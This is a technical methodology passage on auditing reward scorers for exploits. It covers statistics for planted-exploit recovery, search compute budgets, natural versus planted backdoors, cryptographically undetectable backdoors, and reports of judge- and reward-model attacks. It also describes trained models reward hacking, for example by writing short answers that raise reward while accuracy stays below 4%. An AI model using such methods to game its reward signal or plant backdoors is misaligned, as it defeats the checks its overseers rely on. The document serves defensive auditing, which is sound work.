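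### How many planted copies are enough

Twenty recoveries out of twenty look like a perfect score, but a search with a true recovery rate of 86% would achieve this about one time in twenty. If the search recovers all n exploits, the lowest true rate r consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$r^n = 0.05, \qquad r = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For n = 20 this gives 86%. Supporting a recovery rate of 95% requires 59 recoveries out of 59. The table also gives exact binomial bounds for results with some misses.

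| Planted exploits | Recovered | Rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 86% |
| 20 | 19 | 78% |
| 20 | 18 | 72% |
| 29 | 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 59 | 95% |
| 93 | 92 | 95% |
| 299 | 299 | 99% |

The auditor should choose the number of copies in advance, because adding copies after a miss until the figures look good makes the stated confidence too high.

The same numbers apply to a budget read from the curve. If the search recovers all twenty exploits and the slowest takes 430 iterations, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that at least 86% of similar exploits take no more than 430 iterations. If the auditor instead set the budget at the eighteenth-fastest recovery, the observed recovery rate would be 90%, but the lower bound at the same confidence level would be only 72%.

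These figures count exploits rather than runs. Twenty successful runs on one planted copy show that the search reliably finds that exploit, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would find a second one. The calculation also treats the exploits as a random sample from a larger group. If the auditor draws every trigger from a list of common nouns, the result applies only to triggers made of common nouns.

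Small samples also make it hard to compare a search with its baseline. Hansen and colleagues point out that four successes out of fifteen are not significantly different from none out of fifteen at the 5% level. So if GCG recovers four of fifteen exploits and random search recovers none, the auditor has not yet shown that the gradient helps.

### Restarts and unequal difficulty

A search that starts from random strings may fail on one run and succeed on the next. If every run has a 30% chance of recovering the exploit, nine independent runs succeed with probability

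$$1 - 0.7^9 \approx 0.96.$$

But exploits can differ widely in their chance of being recovered, even when the average recovery rate is 30%. Perhaps half of them have a 60% chance per run and the other half 1%. Nine runs would then recover nearly all of the easy half but fewer than 9% of the hard half, or about 54% overall. The table adds a third case, in which the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 60%.

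| Runs per exploit | All 30% | Half 60%, half 1% | Spread evenly from 0 to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 31% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 48% | 59% |
| 9 | 96% | 54% | 83% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 63% | 95% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 82% | 98% |

After one run per exploit, the three cases are practically indistinguishable, even though reaching 95% takes nine runs in the first case and 230 in the second. The auditor has to run the search several times on each copy to tell them apart. With three runs each, the search would miss about 34% of exploits in the first case and 52% in the second. An even safer approach is to use all nine runs on every planted copy and count the exploits recovered at least once.

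In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain a similar pattern in repeated attempts by language models, using data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. For a problem with success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with k. Yet for most models, the average failure rate over all problems fell only as a power law, in proportion to k⁻ᵇ for some constant b.

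The difference comes from a few very hard problems, which hardly affect the average failure rate at first but make up most of the remaining failures after many attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. If success rates are spread evenly, b = 1, so in the last column of the table, cutting the failures to a tenth takes about ten times as many runs. One Llama model was an exception because every request succeeded on it within the allowed attempts. Without the very hard cases, its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

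They also suggest a better way of estimating the exponent. They fit a distribution to the problems' individual success rates, rather than a straight line to the average on logarithmic axes. Problems that no attempt solved stay in the data, with rates below the smallest the experiment could detect. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold.

Biroli disputes that the exponent is constant. In attacks on a small Qwen model, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at 100 to 1,000 attempts. In Biroli's model, extremely hard requests are rarer than a power law implies, which accounts for the rise. The model also explains why some curves eventually become exponential. Once the attack has broken every request except the hardest, the curve depends only on that request. With only 20 or 59 planted copies, the far end of an auditor's recovery curve likewise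 depends on one or two exploits.

The disagreement matters if an auditor wants to save money by measuring a few restarts and extrapolating. Biroli fitted several formulas to the first 100 attempts and compared their predictions with results for up to 10,000. The power law's predicted failure rate was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the standard of success. Biroli's own formula was off by a factor of at most about 1.2. However, Biroli excludes searches such as GCG, in which each step builds on the last. Separate GCG runs are independent, so the arithmetic of unequal difficulty applies to them. But nobody has shown that either formula fits GCG, so an auditor who plans to use nine restarts should measure the recovery rate with nine.

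A stricter definition of success can also greatly increase the required budget. Biroli scored the same responses with two automatic judges. The most resistant of 400 requests took around 100 attempts to break according to the lenient judge, and an estimated 20,000 according to the strict one. A budget read from the recovery curve therefore applies only to the lift threshold used to define recovery.

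The auditor also has to choose how long each run lasts. Suppose 20% of runs succeed within 100 iterations and 30% within 500. Five short runs use as many iterations as one long run, and at least one of them succeeds 67% of the time if all the exploits are equally hard to find. *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (Lorenz, 2017) shows that the benefit of restarting depends on the shape of the distribution of running times and not on its scale, so doubling every running time doesn't change whether restarts help. But a search that restarts at 100 iterations will never find exploits that always take longer. The auditor can guard against this by choosing the restart point on copies that include difficult exploits.

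### What one run costs

A forward pass, in which a model processes a text once, takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Take a scorer with eight billion parameters, about the size of Ranard's Qwen3-8B, and prompts of 600 tokens including the target. One scoring then takes 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 600, or 9.6 × 10¹² operations. If GCG scores 512 candidate strings on 16 targets at each iteration, the cost is

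$$9.6 \times 10^{12} \times 512 \times 16 \approx 7.9 \times 10^{16}$$

operations per iteration, or 3.9 × 10¹⁹ for 500 iterations. Computing the gradient adds less than 1%. Ehghaghi and colleagues count a backward pass, which produces the derivatives, as two forward passes, and the search needs it for only one string per iteration.

A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would take about 27 hours for this run. Nine restarts on the real scorer would take about ten days on one GPU, or less with several. Nine restarts on each of 59 planted copies would take 531 runs and around 14,500 GPU hours, so measuring the recovery curve could take 59 times as much compute as the search it is meant to support. Ranard's larger scorer, Kimi K2.6, uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token, which would multiply all these running times by four.

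The auditor can reduce the computation in several ways. On planted copies, the auditor can stop restarting once a run recovers the exploit. With a 30% chance per run, this reduces the average from nine runs to about three, although it removes some of the evidence on unequal difficulty. The search could also score all 512 candidates on four targets and only the best 64 on the other twelve, which takes about a third of the computation. This two-stage scoring changes the search, so the auditor has to measure the recovery curve with it in place. Finally, the scorer can store its computations for the text before the slot, which is the same for every candidate.

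Smaller exploits need larger budgets because they are harder to distinguish from noise. Given the spread in Ranard's data, a planted lift of 0.12 is three standard errors from zero with 16 targets. A lift of 0.04 would need 144 targets to reach three standard errors, so each run would take nine times as much compute. This somewhat overstates the difficulty, since a search compares candidates on the same targets and part of the variation cancels out. Even so, a budget that suits a lift of 0.12 may be far too small for a lift of 0.04.

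### Why iterations are not comparable

An iteration is everything a search does before it updates its string, and some searches do much more computation per iteration than others. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compared the computation in one iteration of several attacks with that needed to generate a 256-token response. An iteration of PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt, is equivalent to 35 responses, an iteration of GCG to 92, and an iteration of a GCG variant that learns from a judge's scores to 392. If each search ran for 500 iterations, the GCG variant would use about eleven times as much computation as PAIR.

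Ehghaghi and colleagues show how this can change a comparison. They gave three attacks ten steps each against a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. The third attack only put each request into ready-made templates.

| Attack | Success within ten steps | Operations to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73% | 400 × 10¹² |
| PAIR | 97% | 39 × 10¹² |
| Templates | 94% | 23 × 10¹² |

The success rates are fairly close, but GCG used about 17 times as much computation as the templates to reach 50%. However, ten steps is a very short GCG run. At 128 candidates per step, it tries 1,280 strings, compared with 256,000 in the run estimated above, so these figures do not show what GCG would achieve with a realistic budget.

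The relative amounts of computation that searches need also depend on the target. Between the half-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of the Qwen model, the computation needed to reach 50% rose twentyfold for GCG but less than threefold for the templates. A ranking of searches on a small scorer may therefore not hold on a large one. With little computation, PAIR succeeded more often on a safety-trained Qwen model than on the version without this training, but with more computation it succeeded less often. Comparing two searches at a single budget could therefore also be misleading.

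Searches that use equal computation can still differ in success if they divide it differently. Beyer and colleagues kept the attacks' optimisation methods unchanged but used less computation on optimisation and more on sampling responses from the target. This raised success by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation. A likelihood scorer returns a fixed score, so there are no responses to sample, but an auditor must still divide computation among iterations, candidates, targets and restarts. Beyer and colleagues also found that only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently improved its prompts during the attack. Much of the other attacks' success came from repeated tries.

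Operation counts do not depend on the hardware or the quality of the code, but they leave out delays, memory limits and how well the work divides among machines. If the auditor pays for each call to a commercial scorer, the number of queries and tokens matters more. It is best to record all of these, along with the computation used by any model that writes candidates. With 16 targets, an eight-billion-parameter writer that generates 2,000 tokens per string adds about a fifth to the computation needed to score it, whereas a writer that uses 200 billion parameters per token would need five times as much computation as the scoring.

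### How many queries recovery needs in theory

A measured recovery curve describes one search. In October 2026, Hwang and Seok published a theory of how well the best possible search could do on classifiers with planted triggers. They define the recovery budget as the smallest number of queries that lets a search succeed with probability at least 1 − δ on every model in a known family. The budget doesn't count computation between queries. This is a stricter standard than a recovery curve, which averages over exploits.

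Random sampling gives a simple upper limit on the search budget. If a share ρ of all candidates works, the chance that L random candidates include none that work is (1 − ρ)ᴸ. If one candidate in a million works and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of failure, Hwang and Seok's formula, which also allows for misjudged candidates, gives 3.7 million candidates. If every candidate's success rate is at least 0.1 away from the threshold, each needs 976 test inputs, for a total of 3.6 billion queries. At the scorer's compute per query, that would equal almost 900 of the GCG runs above. Most of these queries are spent on precisely measuring candidates that don't work, so a quick first check would reduce the total considerably.

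A search that learns from its failures can do much better, but how much better depends on what the failures reveal. Hwang and Seok constructed two families of classifiers, FAST and SLOW, to show this. Each family contains H possible models, each with exactly one working trigger. When the search submits a wrong trigger, it receives the wrong class that the model predicts. In FAST, these predictions repeatedly halve the set of remaining models, while a prediction in SLOW may rule out only one model. For any trigger, however, both families produce each class equally often across the H models.

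| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Yes-or-no answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

The first three rows give the query budgets for guaranteed recovery that Hwang and Seok confirmed on trained image classifiers. The last row applies their formulas, which are log₂(2H/3) for FAST, H/3 − 1 for SLOW, and H − 1 when each query shows only whether a trigger worked. In that last case, a 95% chance of success still takes about 95% as many queries as guaranteed recovery.

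The number and strength of working triggers therefore do not determine the budget, so an auditor cannot calculate it from a trigger's length and lift. The theory does not provide a budget for a likelihood scorer either, because it assumes that the possible models are known in advance and it deals with class labels, whereas a scorer returns a number that could carry more information. A particular search may also fail to use the information it gets. In the pixel-pattern experiment, giving the search the wrong classes raised recovery at the largest budget from 86.7% to 89.2% for BadNet, but lowered it from 8.3% to 7.5% for GRASP.

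The yes-or-no case applies directly to an all-or-nothing trigger. Suppose a scorer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and its two-token trigger has no effect unless both tokens are present in the right order. There are 32,000², or about a billion, possible pairs. Each wrong guess eliminates only one pair, so even a black-box search that never repeats a guess needs about 5 × 10⁸ guesses on average, equivalent to about 2,000 GCG runs of 500 iterations. If the trigger works anywhere in a 20-token slot, each string can test up to 19 adjacent pairs, but the search still needs about 27 million strings on average, or more than 100 runs. If the first token alone produced a measurable part of the lift, the search could find the tokens one at a time, using at most 64,000 strings.

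An auditor should decide before the search whether all-or-nothing triggers belong in the recovery curve. Removing them after the search has missed them would raise the recovery rate without making the search better.

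## Whether success on planted exploits carries over to real ones

A search that recovers 95% of planted exploits will find 95% of real ones only if those are about as easy to find. Nobody appears to have tested this for likelihood scorers. Researchers have compared planted and natural weaknesses in classifiers and found a large difference.

### How planted and natural weaknesses differ

A planted exploit comes from many training examples that contain the same trigger, whereas a natural one is a by-product of training on something else. The planted one may therefore be shorter, take effect more abruptly, or be less connected to the rest of what the model has learned. These differences could make it easier or harder to find.

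*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in models' activations, and these traces look like overfitting. When the researchers removed them, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated data. The researchers warn against treating narrowly fine-tuned models as realistic stand-ins for models trained in more ordinary ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that two models can show a planted behaviour equally often and still differ greatly in general chat ability. It recommends checking a planted model's general abilities and how natural its output is, as well as the planted behaviour.

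In the most direct comparison, Tao and colleagues ran existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, on the 56 normally trained models in which they had found 315 natural backdoors. The scanners found at most 65 of them (21%). The natural backdoors were not especially weak. In one image classifier, a natural patch covering 0.9% of the picture sent 93.82% of 50,000 test images to a single class, while a planted patch in another model covered 4.6% of the picture.

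Much of the gap probably comes from the scanners' assumptions about what a trigger looks like. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that each method for reconstructing triggers assumes a certain form of trigger and does not generalise to others. An auditor testing a likelihood scorer can respond by planting varied exploits, including fluent phrases, unrelated tokens and formatting marks, some of which repair a misfit and some of which only sharpen the predictions. The auditor should report recovery separately for each kind, because an overall rate of 90% could hide the fact that the search found every exploit of nine kinds and none of a tenth.

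Tao and colleagues' study also offers some support for planted controls. They looked for natural counterparts of 20 published kinds of planted backdoor and found them for most, so planted backdoors are realistic in the sense that similar natural ones exist. But a study designed this way cannot reveal natural weaknesses that resemble no planted backdoor. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give a possible example. One image classifier performed very differently on military facilities when the picture dated from between eight and nine in the morning. A search for a patch of pixels would never find this dependence on time of day. Reese and colleagues also note that very few studies have looked for natural weaknesses of this general sort in large language models.

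### Natural exploits in judges and reward models

An auditor can supplement planted exploits with natural ones already found by other means. Most known examples come from judges and trained reward models. They show what natural exploits can look like, but an auditor cannot simply transfer them to a likelihood scorer.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found their exploit when a training run failed. The model had begun giving answers of fewer than 30 tokens, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge was marking them correct. Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten such strings as complete answers to various judges. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were stock openings, including three translations of "Solution". On one set of questions from many subjects, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge from the failed run marked "Thought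 process:" correct 67.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude 4.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) searches for such strings automatically. The method takes a question, adds a cue for the final step of a solution, and uses the judge model itself to find the 300 most probable next tokens. It extends these to as many as seven tokens while narrowing the list to five, and tests every candidate as a complete answer. The search needs no derivatives and produces text that a model in training might plausibly write.

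The experiment covered six general-purpose judges and four datasets. In 22 of the 24 combinations, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string in the pool that produced a false positive, and one pool held 936 strings. The median string worked on 30.3% of questions. Counted the same way as the pools, Zhao and colleagues' ten strings averaged between 54% and 72% on three of the datasets and 96.5% on the fourth.

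These two studies also show the danger of relying on known exploits. Zhao and colleagues had repaired a judge by fine-tuning it on 20,000 empty opening sentences labelled as wrong, along with 160,000 ordinary examples. When Li and colleagues tested a repaired judge on the MATH benchmark, the ten original strings never fooled it, but the new pool did on 9.63% of questions. Known exploits are also a biased sample because somebody managed to find them, so a search that recovers all of them may still miss ones that are harder to find.

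Li and colleagues ran a small positive control. Strings found on other models had produced no false positives on MATH with a judge called General-Verifier, but a different attack, which imitated the formatting of a chat prompt, had a false positive rate of 32%. They concluded that the first result measured only how well the strings transferred, not whether the judge was sound. The exact set-up may also matter, since Zhao and colleagues had recorded a rate of 66.8% on MATH using a single blank space against a judge of the same name.

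In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They used derivatives to find up to 100 tokens that would raise the reward of flawed solutions to competition problems. The table gives average rewards. The two families use different scales, so only changes within a row are comparable.

| Reward model | No added tokens | With optimised tokens |
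|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.954 (100 tokens) |
| Skywork, 7 billion parameters | 0.287 | 0.352 (50 tokens) |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 0.658 | 0.437 (100 tokens) |

On the smallest model, the same 100 tokens raised the reward of flawed solutions to the following year's problems from 0.305 to 0.924, so they were not fitted to particular questions. The search failed on the Qwen model, where the tokens it chose lowered the reward. Natural exploits can thus differ greatly between models that do the same job, and an auditor should be wary of assuming that a recovery rate measured on one scorer applies to another.

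Only one of these examples, the repetitive answers in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, involved a likelihood reward. This reward was a bonus added to the reward from a program that checked whether answers obeyed formatting instructions. Training with both lowered answer quality from 3.98 to 1.91 on a ten-point scale. In a control run, training with the program's reward alone lowered it to 2.16, so most of the fall would probably have happened without the bonus. Adding the bonus changed the bad answers from very short ones, averaging 152 tokens, to repetitive ones. Very little reward was needed to cause this change, since the bonus could never exceed 0.1 and the repetitive answers earned roughly half of that.

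"Copper thesis window" is unusual compared with these natural exploits, many of which are common phrases, have many working variants and succeed on only some inputs. Tiwari and colleagues also measured how the reward changed when they perturbed their 100 optimised tokens. The region of high reward was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens, so the exploit still worked after small changes. An auditor should therefore include some planted phrases that have working paraphrases and whose effect varies between targets.

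For a likelihood scorer, the closest known natural example is Ranard's sentence about "equations involving some sums". An auditor can use it for a quick test without planting anything. The test is to run the search on the same toy prompt, with the target's symbols banned, and check whether the output scores as well as the sentence Ranard wrote by hand.

### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

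Some backdoors cannot be found by any search, even one the auditor has tested well. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) constructs one from digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key that produces a signature for any message and a public key that lets anyone check the signature. The backdoored classifier treats part of its input as a message and another part as a signature, and changes its answer whenever the signature is valid.

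An auditor with the weights may be able to see the checking mechanism but cannot produce a valid signature. If secure signatures exist, no efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help the auditor make a new one either.

A second construction also hides the backdoor's existence. For certain simple networks with one hidden layer, the attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with its random numbers. If certain lattice problems are as hard as is commonly assumed, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with full access to the weights and training data.

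These results concern classifiers, but the signature idea would apply equally well to a scorer that raised the target's likelihood whenever the auxiliary string contained a valid signature. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) mentions earlier work that built cryptographic operations into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A search of a scorer with such a signature backdoor would find nothing, even if it recovered every exploit the auditor had planted in copies of the scorer. Searching therefore can never show that an untrusted supplier's scorer is free of exploits.

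Ordinary training may not hide weaknesses this well. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from natural adversarial examples, which anyone can exploit without a key. Their backdoors also need a much smaller change to the input, and they can exist even when the normal training algorithm produces no adversarial examples.

Kaneko proves a limit in the other direction, that a secret trigger rule too hard to learn from labelled examples is also too hard to install through them. Suppose an attacker installs a rule only by labelling training examples according to it, and the trained model then applies the rule correctly to new inputs. Anyone with the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training, which would give them a model that also applies it.

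Kaneko tested this with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The simple rule required a response if the number at one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied every number by a secret weight, added the results, and required a response if the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, four chat models learned the simple rule with 86–94% accuracy, and models trained to reconstruct it reached 85–93%. Both groups stayed at chance, about 50%, on the hard rule, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

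An auditor who plants exploits by fine-tuning on labelled examples therefore cannot reproduce the cryptographic kind. But Kaneko's theorem gives little assurance that natural exploits can be found, because it assumes that the defender already has examples of working triggers. An all-or-nothing trigger, for instance, can be easy to learn from examples and almost impossible to find without them. None of these theorems rules out a natural exploit that is just as hard to find, even though it involves no cryptography.

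Cryptographic exploits are less of a concern for a reward audit because training is also a search with limited computation. A system in training could not find such an exploit any more than the auditor could, unless it already had the key, perhaps because the same supplier provided both the system and the scorer. The more ordinary worry is an exploit that a long training run could find but the audit could not within its compute budget.

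### How much to discount a failed search

The effect of unrepresentative controls on a negative result follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability, before the search, that the scorer has an exploit of the relevant size. Let s be the recovery rate on planted exploits and c the share of real exploits that resemble them. Assume that the search finds resembling exploits at the rate s and never finds the others, and that testing on fresh targets removes false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the probability that there is an exploit is

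$$\Pr(\text{exploit}\mid\text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-cs)}{1-\pi c s}.$$

This example uses even prior odds that a real exploit exists and a 95% recovery rate on planted exploits. If all real exploits resemble the planted ones, the probability that one exists after a search finds none is 0.025/0.525, or about 5%. If only half resemble them and the search misses the rest, the probability is 0.2625/0.7625, or about 34%. The table gives further values, all from even prior odds.

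| Real exploits that resemble the planted ones | Recovery rate 80% | Recovery rate 95% | Recovery rate 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 22% | 13% | 9% |
| 75% | 29% | 22% | 20% |
| 50% | 38% | 34% | 33% |
| 25% | 44% | 43% | 43% |

When the search cannot find half of real exploits, raising the recovery rate from 95% to 99.9% makes almost no difference. Supporting a rate of 99.9% at 95% confidence also takes nearly 3,000 recoveries without a miss. An auditor who has already shown 95% would do better to use the remaining computation for new kinds of planted exploit or a different kind of search.

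Nobody has measured c for a likelihood scorer. The scanners that Tao and colleagues tested found about 21% of the known natural backdoors. If cs were also 21%, a failed search would lower the probability of an exploit only from 50% to 44%. This figure is pessimistic, because the scanners were built for narrower kinds of trigger and an auditor can vary the controls. It would be better to estimate cs directly, by taking exploits that other people found in similar scorers by other methods and measuring what fraction the search recovers. This estimate will probably be too high, because exploits that are easy to find are more likely to be in the sample.

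The probability that a scorer has a real exploit may also start above 50%, since all 56 of Tao and colleagues' classifiers had at least one natural backdoor. Suppose it starts at 90%, and a search that recovers 95% of planted exploits finds no real one. The probability then falls to 31% if all real exploits resemble the planted ones, but only to 83% if half do. If it starts at 10% and half resemble them, it falls to under 6%.

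The formula assumes the scorer has at most one exploit. If a flawed scorer has several, a search has more chances to find one, so finding nothing is stronger evidence that the scorer has none. For example, if a flawed scorer had three exploits and each independently had an even chance of resembling the planted ones, the 34% would drop to 13%. But exploits in one scorer probably share causes, so a search that cannot reach one may well miss them all.

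### What a search for fixed strings leaves untested

A control with fixed triggers tests a search for fixed strings. A system in training has more freedom, because it reads the visible context and can write a different string each time. If g(X, z) is the lift of string z in context X, then

$$\mathbb{E}_X\Big[\max_z g(X,z)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_z\, \mathbb{E}_X\big[g(X,z)\big].$$

Suppose the scorer underestimates how often equations end with punctuation in one journal and overestimates it in another, and the journal is clear from the context. A prefix that encourages punctuation gains 0.1 in the first journal and loses 0.1 in the second, so its average lift is zero. A system that chooses the right prefix for each journal gains 0.1 in both. The ceiling on content-free lift applies within each context, but it allows this gain.

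Some strings fool a judge in only one context. Li and colleagues searched the judge Omni-Judge using its own predictions and found 526 strings that it accepted as correct. Of these, 491 contained the right answer, and each of the other 35 worked on only one question. A search for a universal string would have discarded all 35.

Researchers can also deliberately train a model to write tailored text. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write instructions for each question, and a second, frozen chat model followed them when answering. A judge's average rating of the answers rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of ten. Adding a fixed phrase to every answer raised it only to 7.41, although other researchers had developed that phrase on different data. To test for tailored exploits in a likelihood scorer, an auditor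 could plant a trigger that depends on the context, such as "copper" followed by the first symbol of the visible equation. The search would then have to optimise a small model that writes strings from the context.

Another untested route is to mix a real forecast with a little priming. A string's effect on its own is a poor guide to its effect when combined with other text. When Li and colleagues added their strings to complete but wrong solutions, the average false-positive rate was 58.1% on Omni-Judge and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges. The same judges had accepted a string from the pool as a complete answer on more than 90% of questions in nearly every test. On a likelihood scorer, the effect of priming could shrink or grow when a forecast is present. The auditor can test this by filling most of the slot with a real forecast, letting the search write the last few tokens, and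 counting only the gain over the forecast alone. The planted trigger then has to work at the end of a forecast too.

Long training can find exploits that no added string could express. Tiwari and colleagues' experiment with the Qwen reward model is the clearest example. Their search could not raise the reward by inserting tokens between the question and a flawed solution, because this model's reward is the lowest score of any step and the flawed step kept it low. A model trained against the same scorer raised its reward by writing very little, which left few steps that could be wrong. Across their training experiments, rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy on the problems stayed below 4%.

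An auditor can add training to the audit by running a small reinforcement-learning pilot against the scorer and another against a copy with a planted exploit. One run of each is not enough. Li and colleagues trained models against an unrepaired Qwen judge without giving them any attack strings. Five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, collapsed into false positives. At the GSM8K rate, a single pilot would miss the problem 70% of the time.

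The same experiment is one of the better reasons to think that search results carry over to training. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the judge to reject strings from their search and repeated the runs. None of the ten runs on either dataset collapsed, so the strings had exposed something that mattered in training. With only ten runs per dataset, the true collapse rate on each could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

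### How to word a negative result

"The scorer is robust to adversarial search" claims far more than a failed search can support. A useful statement names the kind of exploit, the size of its effect, the recovery rate on planted copies and the search budget. For the equation benchmark, it might read as follows, with invented results:

> We searched for a fixed string of up to 20 tokens that raises the floored log-likelihood of equation endings from recent physics papers by at least 0.12 per token on average. The scorer was Qwen3-8B. We ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient from nine random starting strings, each for 500 iterations with 512 candidates and 16 targets, using about 240 GPU hours in total. With the same settings and budget, the search recovered all 59 planted exploits that we had not used for tuning, each a three-token trigger with partial rewards and a lift of 0.12. We can therefore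 say with 95% confidence that the search recovers at least 95% of exploits of that kind. On the original scorer, no string passed the confirmation test on unseen papers. We did not test strings written for a particular equation, strings added to a forecast, strings longer than 20 tokens, or behaviour learned in training. The search could not have found a cryptographic backdoor.

The effect size in the statement must match that of the planted exploits. In this example, a string needs a lift of only 0.06 to pass the confirmation test, but the auditor has not measured how often the search finds exploits that small. To claim that the scorer has no exploit above 0.06, the auditor would need to plant copies with a lift of 0.06 and would probably need a larger budget.

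The statement also leaves out the probability that the scorer is sound, because that depends on π and c, and readers may reasonably disagree about both. An auditor who gives a probability should state the assumptions behind it: "Starting from even odds, and assuming that half of real exploits resemble the planted ones, we put the chance of a remaining exploit at 34%." A reader who thinks the share is nearer 90% can then recalculate the chance as 13%.
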